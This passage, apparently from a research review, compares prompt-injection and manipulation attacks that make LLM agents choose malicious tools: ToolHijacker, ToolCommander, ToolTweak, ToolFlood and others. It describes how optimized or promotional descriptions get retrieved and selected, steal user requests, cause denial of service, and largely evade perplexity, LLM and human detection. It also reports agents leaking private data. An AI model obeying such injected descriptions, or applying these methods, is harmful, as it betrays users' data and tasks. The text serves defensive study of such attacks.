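| Perplexity | ToolBench | 100% | 90% | 0.85% |
| Windowed perplexity | MetaTool | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Windowed perplexity | ToolBench | 100% | 80% | 2.99% |

No detector caught any of the gradient-free documents. But each miss rate is based on only ten malicious documents, so one document changes it by ten points. If those ten were a random sample, catching none of them would still be compatible with a true detection rate as high as about 26%. The 50% miss rate for windowed perplexity is even less certain.

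The detectors' false-alarm rates would make them impractical in a large tool library. On ToolBench, windowed perplexity detection caught two malicious tool documents from the gradient-based attack but also flagged about 290 benign ones.

Known-answer detection may fail because an order to choose a certain tool has little effect on a model that has no tools to choose from, so the detecting LLM still repeats the phrase. Shi and colleagues did not test this explanation. Perplexity detection fails on the gradient-free documents because their sentences are fluent, and the perplexity loss makes the gradient-based ones less conspicuous too. Benign tool documents can also have high perplexity. In *A2M* (2026), a study of another attack on MCP agents, 43.9% of benign tools exceeded a perplexity of 100, a larger share than in any of the four types of malicious content tested.

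### Human reviewers

Shi and colleagues asked six people to classify tool documents as malicious or benign in ToolBench libraries of 200, 400 and 600 tools, each containing seven malicious ones. The participants missed 86% of the gradient-free documents at every library size. For the gradient-based documents, they missed 86%, 100% and 71%, respectively. They wrongly flagged between 5.6% and 30.4% of the benign tools.

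Across the six combinations of library size and attack version, reviewers flagged 6 of 42 malicious documents (14%) and 388 of 2,358 benign ones (16%), based on converting the reported rates back into counts. They were no more likely to flag a malicious document than a benign one. But every rate matches a whole number of tools, which suggests that each combination had only one reviewer, or one joint verdict. The study therefore provides little evidence about how people differ, and someone reading hundreds of terse tool documents may well have stopped paying close attention.

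### A conflicting outside test

Dai and colleagues re-ran ToolHijacker and reached a different conclusion about how hard it is to detect. The table shows its attack success rate (ASR) for each target LLM in their ten-tool tests.

| Target LLM | ASR, real MCP tools | ASR, MetaTool |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (used for optimization) | 75.17% | 82.97% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 42.55% | 58.15% |
| Qwen3 32B | 71.63% | 65.95% |
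| Qwen3.8 27B | 71.63% | 62.41% |
| GPT-5 | 80.85% | 88.65% |

ToolHijacker also worked on tasks that required several tools, with an ASR of 69.2% on MetaTool and 73.7% on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of multi-step tasks with real MCP servers.

Dai and colleagues tested four MCP malware detectors, which flagged between 0% and 8.51% of ToolHijacker's descriptions. This contradicts their introduction, which says that existing detectors of this kind easily catch ToolHijacker because of its imperative wording. A general LLM-based detector that they adapted from PromptArmor, an existing defense against prompt injection, flagged 85.3% of ToolHijacker's descriptions for the real MCP tools and 78.7% for MetaTool.

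They do not report how often this detector flags benign descriptions, so its practical value is uncertain. It almost never flagged the three less conspicuous attacks in the same test, so it probably doesn't flag every tool description. Another detector, PromptLocate, flagged every benign description, and Dai and colleagues left it out of the comparison.

Human reviewers also found ToolHijacker's descriptions more suspicious than benign ones. Dai and colleagues asked 20 participants to rank sets of six descriptions, one benign and five malicious, from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6). ToolHijacker's descriptions had an average rank of 2.68, compared with 4.03 for the benign ones, a statistically significant difference.

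Both sets of findings can hold because the tests measured different things. Known-answer detection checks whether a text distracts a model from an unrelated task, and perplexity checks whether the text is unusual. A fluent instruction to choose a tool can pass both, but it stands out to an LLM that looks specifically for injected instructions. The prompt matters as much as the model. MCP-Shield, one of the four MCP detectors, used Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge and still flagged none of the descriptions. The human studies also used different tasks. Dai and colleagues' participants ranked the malicious descriptions alongside a benign description of the same tool, which is far easier than searching a library of hundreds.

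A filter for imperative wording would therefore help against ToolHijacker, but an attacker could respond with subtler wording. Dai and colleagues' own attack had a higher ASR than ToolHijacker in their main tests and almost never triggered a detector. *ContextLeak* (2026) describes another attack through tool descriptions, which existing detectors, including PromptArmor and DataSentinel, largely failed to detect.

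### Rewriting descriptions and restricting tools

A different approach is to keep the attacker's wording from the model, most simply by paraphrasing tool descriptions before the agent reads them. Against the attack in *A2M*, this reduced the average success rate across five models only from 80.7% to 72.5%, perhaps because a faithful paraphrase preserves the misleading claims.

Ye and colleagues discard the developer's description and generate a new one from the tool's code. Their system, TRUSTDESC, first extracts the code that the tool uses, then removes comments and shortens long names that could carry a hidden message. An LLM describes what the remaining code does. Finally, the system runs the tool on test tasks and deletes claims that the results don't support. Replacing the description would remove both $R$ and $S$ from a ToolHijacker attack. On 52 tools from 12 MCP servers, the new descriptions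 raised task success by 4.3% on average and cost about 1.3 cents each.

An attacker can still try to mislead the system through the code. When Ye and colleagues planted misleading names in the code, the attack succeeded between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time over 15 rounds. They stress that the rate didn't rise steadily, but it is high for a defended system. The defense also needs the tool's source code, which a user may not have if the tool runs on someone else's server.

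Other defenses restrict what an agent may do instead of judging what it reads. One example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Shi and colleagues object that such policy-based defenses assume the agent already has the right tools for its task, whereas ToolHijacker interferes with how the agent chooses them. A rule that permits only approved tools won't stop the agent from choosing a malicious tool that is on the approved list.

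The objection holds for selection, but a policy could still limit the damage afterwards, for instance by preventing a tool that finds pictures of space from receiving the user's emails. Shi and colleagues' tests stop at selection, so they cannot measure that benefit. Ye and colleagues add that suitable policies are hard to write for general-purpose agents. *Beyond Plain MCP* concludes from its router test that a model's choice of tools should never count as permission to use them.

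## How ToolHijacker differs from ToolCommander and later attacks

ToolHijacker's tests end when the agent names the malicious tool. In ToolCommander, an attack published four months earlier, in December 2024, the malicious tools go on to collect users' requests and then return false messages that change what the agent does next.

### How ToolCommander works

*From Allies to Adversaries* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents ToolCommander, an attack designed for agents in which the LLM repeatedly calls a tool, reads the response and decides on its next step. The attack needs the retriever to return the injected tool, the LLM to call it, and the tool's response to steer what the LLM does afterwards. ToolHijacker needs only the retriever to return its tool and the LLM to select it.

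The attacker starts with a set of requests that users might make. In the main version of the attack, an optimizer adds a string of tokens to the tool's description and uses the retriever's gradients to move the description closer to those requests. To get the tool called, the attacker relies on a text that presents the tool as a necessary step before using any other. Wang and colleagues wrote this text by hand and used it for every target, whereas ToolHijacker optimizes $S$ for each task.

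In the first stage, the injected tool lists the user's request as one of its inputs, so an agent that calls the tool sends the request to the attacker. In the paper's example, the agent sent a shortened version. The attacker adds the stolen requests to the original set and builds new tools from them.

The second stage promotes a favored tool, which the attacker does not alter. If the favored tool is on the shortlist, the injected tool returns an instruction to use it, whether or not the request calls for it. If it isn't, the injected tool returns a claim that the other tools are unavailable, and the agent may give up on the request. The paper calls the first outcome unscheduled tool calling and the second denial of service. A company could use either one against its competitors.

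### ToolCommander's results

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on ToolBench. They selected requests containing the keywords "YouTube", "email" or "stock", used 40% of them to build the malicious tools and kept the rest for testing. That left 19, 46 and 48 test requests, respectively. In the first stage they injected one tool for each training request, for totals of 14, 31 and 33. They used two retrievers, one trained on ToolBench and the other, Contriever, a general-purpose model.

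The table shows how often the retriever returned an injected tool for the test requests, and how often each LLM then selected it.

| Retriever | Keyword | Retrieved | Stolen, GPT-4o mini | Stolen, Llama 3 8B | Stolen, Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | YouTube | 42.1% | 42.1% | 36.9% | 14.0% |
| ToolBench | email | 50.0% | 50.0% | 23.9% | 13.8% |
| ToolBench | stock | 57.6% | 56.3% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
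| Contriever | YouTube | 82.5% | 75.4% | 61.4% | 14.0% |
| Contriever | email | 80.4% | 78.3% | 54.4% | 15.2% |
| Contriever | stock | 91.7% | 91.7% | 88.2% | 38.5% |

GPT-4o mini leaked the user's request nearly every time the retriever returned an injected tool, so retrieval was the main obstacle for the attacker. Qwen2 leaked requests far less often. Wang and colleagues interpret this as resilience, though a model that often makes faulty tool calls would also leak fewer requests.

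The second-stage percentages count only requests for which the agent called the injected tool, which makes them look higher. Denial of service succeeded at least 98% of the time with GPT-4o mini and 71% to 100% of the time with Qwen2. With Llama 3 it succeeded only 7% to 41% of the time, because that model tended to follow the false message and look for the favored tool instead of giving up. The rate of unneeded calls to the favored tool ranged from 0% to 100%. Some of these rates are based on very few cases. In one test on unseen email requests, Llama 3's rate of unneeded calls was 100%, but it had called the injected tool for only six of the 46 requests.

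Wang and colleagues conclude that stolen requests make the second stage much more effective, but their figures don't establish this because they scored the tools built with stolen requests on those same requests. Tools built and scored on the training requests alone were called more often in 14 of the 18 combinations of keyword, retriever and LLM. The attacker does learn from stolen requests what users really ask for, but a fair test would score both sets of tools on new requests.

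ToolCommander is much weaker when the attacker can't see inside the retriever. In that case, it uses the target requests themselves as the tool's description. The ToolBench retriever returned the resulting tools for 1 of 19 unseen YouTube requests (5%), 12 of 46 email requests (26%) and 9 of 48 stock requests (19%).

However, these weaker tools are harder to detect. Their average perplexity was 16, close to the 13 of benign tools, compared with 267 for the gradient-optimized ones. Wang and colleagues also tried SmoothLLM, a defense that randomly changes characters in the input. It cut retrieval of the injected tools from 99% to 42% in tests with GPT-4o mini and to 31% with Llama 3, but it also interfered with the retrieval of legitimate tools.

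### Comparing the two attacks

| | ToolHijacker | ToolCommander |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make the agent choose the malicious tool for one target task | Steal requests, then cause denial of service or unneeded calls to a favored tool |
| Attacker's knowledge | No-box | No access to the LLM or tool library; full access to the retriever in the main tests |
| Tools injected | One per target task | One per training request in the first stage (14, 31 or 33) |
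| Use of stolen requests | None | Builds second-stage tools from them |
| What manipulates the agent | The tool's description | The description gets the tool called, and its response steers later steps |
| Success measure | Share of task descriptions for which the agent selects the tool | Share of requests stolen; in the second stage, share of relevant calls that have the intended effect |

Shi and colleagues did not include ToolCommander among their seven baselines, and the two papers' percentages cannot be ranked against each other. ToolHijacker's 100 task descriptions all express the same task, while ToolCommander's requests may share little more than a keyword, which makes them harder to cover. But ToolCommander's agent can call several tools in turn, so an injected tool can succeed without displacing the right one, whereas ToolHijacker's agent selects only one tool.

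Both teams used PoisonedRAG as a baseline, but each adapted it differently, so it doesn't provide a common scale either. In Wang and colleagues' privacy-theft test, PoisonedRAG scored between 10.5% and 33.3%. ToolCommander scored much higher for YouTube and stock requests, but only two percentage points higher, or about one request, for email.

### Was ToolHijacker the first?

In their introduction, Shi and colleagues call ToolHijacker the first prompt injection attack on tool selection in a no-box scenario. They repeat the claim in their list of contributions, but without the no-box condition.

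The broader claim is hard to defend because ToolCommander had already used tool descriptions to get malicious tools retrieved and called. Wang and colleagues distinguish their work from prompt injection, but an instruction in a tool description that the agent must call the tool fits Shi and colleagues' use of the term. Shi and colleagues also write that JudgeDeceiver, one of their baselines, focuses specifically on manipulating tool selection.

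The narrower claim is stronger, though ToolCommander comes close to it. ToolCommander's version for a hidden retriever assumes that the attacker can observe the retriever's output, but the method doesn't use that output and would work without it. However, it did not succeed on unseen requests. ToolHijacker's advance was to optimize for both retrieval and selection without access to the target and still succeed most of the time on wordings the attacker had never seen.

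Later papers make similar claims. Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attractive Metadata Attack*, call theirs the first attack to modify a tool's name, description and input schema to get an agent to use it. They posted it in August 2025, four months after ToolHijacker. Unlike ToolHijacker, their attack is meant to work without any injected instruction.

### Persuading the agent without giving orders

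ToolHijacker's results don't show how much of its success comes from instructions in $S$ and how much from promotional wording. Three attacks from 2025 help answer this because they rely largely on making a tool sound attractive. Their experiments mostly involve choosing among a few available tools, without a search through a large library.

In the Attractive Metadata Attack, an LLM writes batches of tool names, descriptions and input schemas, and the attacker measures the share of sample requests, $p$, for which an agent picks each one. Candidates advance according to

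$$V = p + \lambda\,(p - p_{\text{parent}})$$

where $p_{\text{parent}}$ is the score of the version from which the candidate was developed and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. The second term rewards recent improvement, so the search can keep a promising candidate that isn't yet among the best. Mo and colleagues report success rates of 81% to 95% across ten simulated scenarios and four LLMs. They also gave each agent a made-up user profile with 11 kinds of personal information and an instruction not to disclose them, and found significant leakage while the agent still completed its main task. ToolHijacker's tests have no equivalent of this measurement. The conference abstract of *Attractive Metadata Attack* adds that attackers can combine the method with prompt injection for a stronger effect.

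Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MPMA*, studied how a provider of paid MCP servers could attract more business. They put one manipulated server alongside five competitors in the coding agent Cline and tested eight kinds of server and five LLMs, with ten requests per server. Bluntly claiming that the tool was the best succeeded 100% of the time in almost every setting. Subtler descriptions borrowed styles from advertising, such as apparent expert endorsement. A genetic algorithm then repeatedly varied and recombined these descriptions, selecting for those that looked less suspicious rather than those that LLMs chose more often.

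The subtler versions averaged 91.9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 78.8% on DeepSeek-V3, 73.8% on Qwen3, 62.8% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 22.2% on GPT-4o. The study compares these averages with a baseline of 16.7%, which assumes that an agent would otherwise choose evenly among six servers. That assumption is doubtful because many individual results are exactly 0% or 100%. The models often made the same choice for all ten requests, and they may have strongly favored certain servers even without manipulation. In a small test where six of eight servers used manipulative descriptions, DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini all chose one of the two servers without them. Excessive promotion may therefore backfire, although this test covered only one kind of server.

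*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) avoids the baseline problem by measuring how often agents choose each tool before the attack. For each of ten tasks with five similar tools, an LLM revised one tool's name and description over ten rounds. The attacker can see the competing tools, a sample of requests and how often agents choose each tool, which is much more than ToolHijacker's attacker knows. The table shows the average selection rate, using the best version from any round for ToolTweak. The last column gives the rate when a fixed set of promotional claims is added to each description, with no search.

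| Target LLM | No attack | ToolTweak | Fixed claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 19.0% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 38.1% |

The fixed claims did better on five of the six models. Since a simple text can sometimes match an optimized one, it seems more important that Shi and colleagues didn't test an unoptimized command attached to ToolHijacker's own $R$. The fixed text also directly recommends calling the tool whenever possible, so it doesn't test persuasion alone.

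Sneh and colleagues tested a defense in which the target LLM first rewrites all descriptions in an objective style. The fixed claims fell to between 20% and 38%, while the descriptions ToolTweak found by search still scored between 27% and 63%. An attacker who optimized against the rewriting recovered part of the loss.

### Controlling what the agent sees

ToolHijacker leaves up to four benign tools on a shortlist of five. *ToolFlood*, first posted in March 2026, describes an attack that tries to remove them all. It succeeds for a request $q$ when

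$$a^{(k)}(q) < b^{(1)}(q)$$

where $a^{(k)}(q)$ is the embedding distance from the request to the attacker's $k$-th closest tool and $b^{(1)}(q)$ is the distance to the closest benign tool. An LLM generates thousands of candidate descriptions, each meant to suit a group of similar requests. The attacker then repeatedly adds the candidate that covers the most requests still short of $k$ nearby malicious tools.

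On a ToolBench library of 11,759 tools, the attack used an average of 145 malicious tools per task, about 1.2% of the library. These tools filled the entire shortlist for 91% of unseen requests, and the three LLMs tested chose a malicious tool between 94.6% and 96.1% of the time. With only five malicious tools, the attack succeeded 64% of the time, although they filled the shortlist for 31% of requests.

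ToolFlood's tests include the Attractive Metadata Attack and ToolTweak as baselines on the smaller MetaTool library, but none of them include ToolHijacker. With ten malicious tools per attack and GPT-4o choosing the tool, all three attacks had success rates between 75% and 77%. ToolFlood filled the shortlist far more often, at 76% compared with 45% and 28% for the other two.

The two approaches call for different defenses. ToolFlood's descriptions contain no instructions, and in the defense tests a prompt injection filter left its success rate at 84.8%. Limiting each publisher to two tools on the shortlist cut the rate to 41.4%, though an attacker with several accounts could get around this. The limit would have no effect on ToolHijacker, which needs only one tool.

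An attacker can also target a router. Besides the prompted router described earlier, the small pilot in *Beyond Plain MCP* tested routers that score each tool separately. The instruction in the poisoned description worked less reliably on them, but they still exposed the tool to the agent in 62% of tasks after special training and 69% without it. These figures measure exposure, so they are closer to ToolHijacker's AHR than to its ASR.

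### Confusing one provider with another

During ToolTweak's optimization, Gemini sometimes copied a competitor's tool name after failing to make its own tool more popular. The test setup rejected duplicate names, but MCP requires names to be unique only within one server, so two providers can offer tools with the same name.

*When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani, 2026) tested agents that each had one legitimate tool for fetching a dataset and one from an attacker. The researchers varied whether the attacker's tool copied the legitimate tool's name and whether it accepted the same inputs. They also varied its description, which was unrelated, copied or made to sound more official. They ran 50 trials of each of the 12 combinations on five LLMs.

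When the attacker's tool had a copied name and description and compatible inputs, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 chose it every time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in 84% of trials. Claude Sonnet 5 chose it in 6% and asked for clarification in the other 94%. The three 100% rates are puzzling, because one might expect a model to pick the wrong tool about half the time when the two are almost identical. The order of the tools or the client's handling of duplicate names may have contributed. When an official-sounding description replaced the copied one, the same three models chose the attacker's tool in 96% to 100% of trials.

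When the attacker's tool still had a copied name and description but incompatible inputs, no model chose it. ToolHijacker doesn't change a tool's interface details, and Shi and colleagues' selection prompt includes only names and descriptions, so their tests could not reveal such an effect. If an agent also sees the inputs, a persuasive description may not be enough when those inputs don't suit the request.

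### Public tool hubs

All of these attacks ran in test environments, so their success rates don't show how often anyone has planted an optimized description on a public hub. *ToolFlood* reports that publishing a tool on the official MCP Registry, Smithery, Glama, mcp.so or OpenAI's GPT Store requires little more than a free account or a cheap domain name. By default, these hubs do not verify a publisher's identity, limit the number of tools or review content in advance, and they typically deal with abuse only after an agent has used the tool.

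Stricter tool hubs would make publishing harder, but attackers can also take over a trusted publisher. *ToolFlood* cites two incidents at npm, a registry of JavaScript code packages. In September 2025, a worm used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of more than 500 packages. In May 2026, attackers hijacked the release process of the TanStack project and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, all with valid proof of origin. A tool hub that relies on verified publishers would face the same risk, although neither incident involved tool descriptions.
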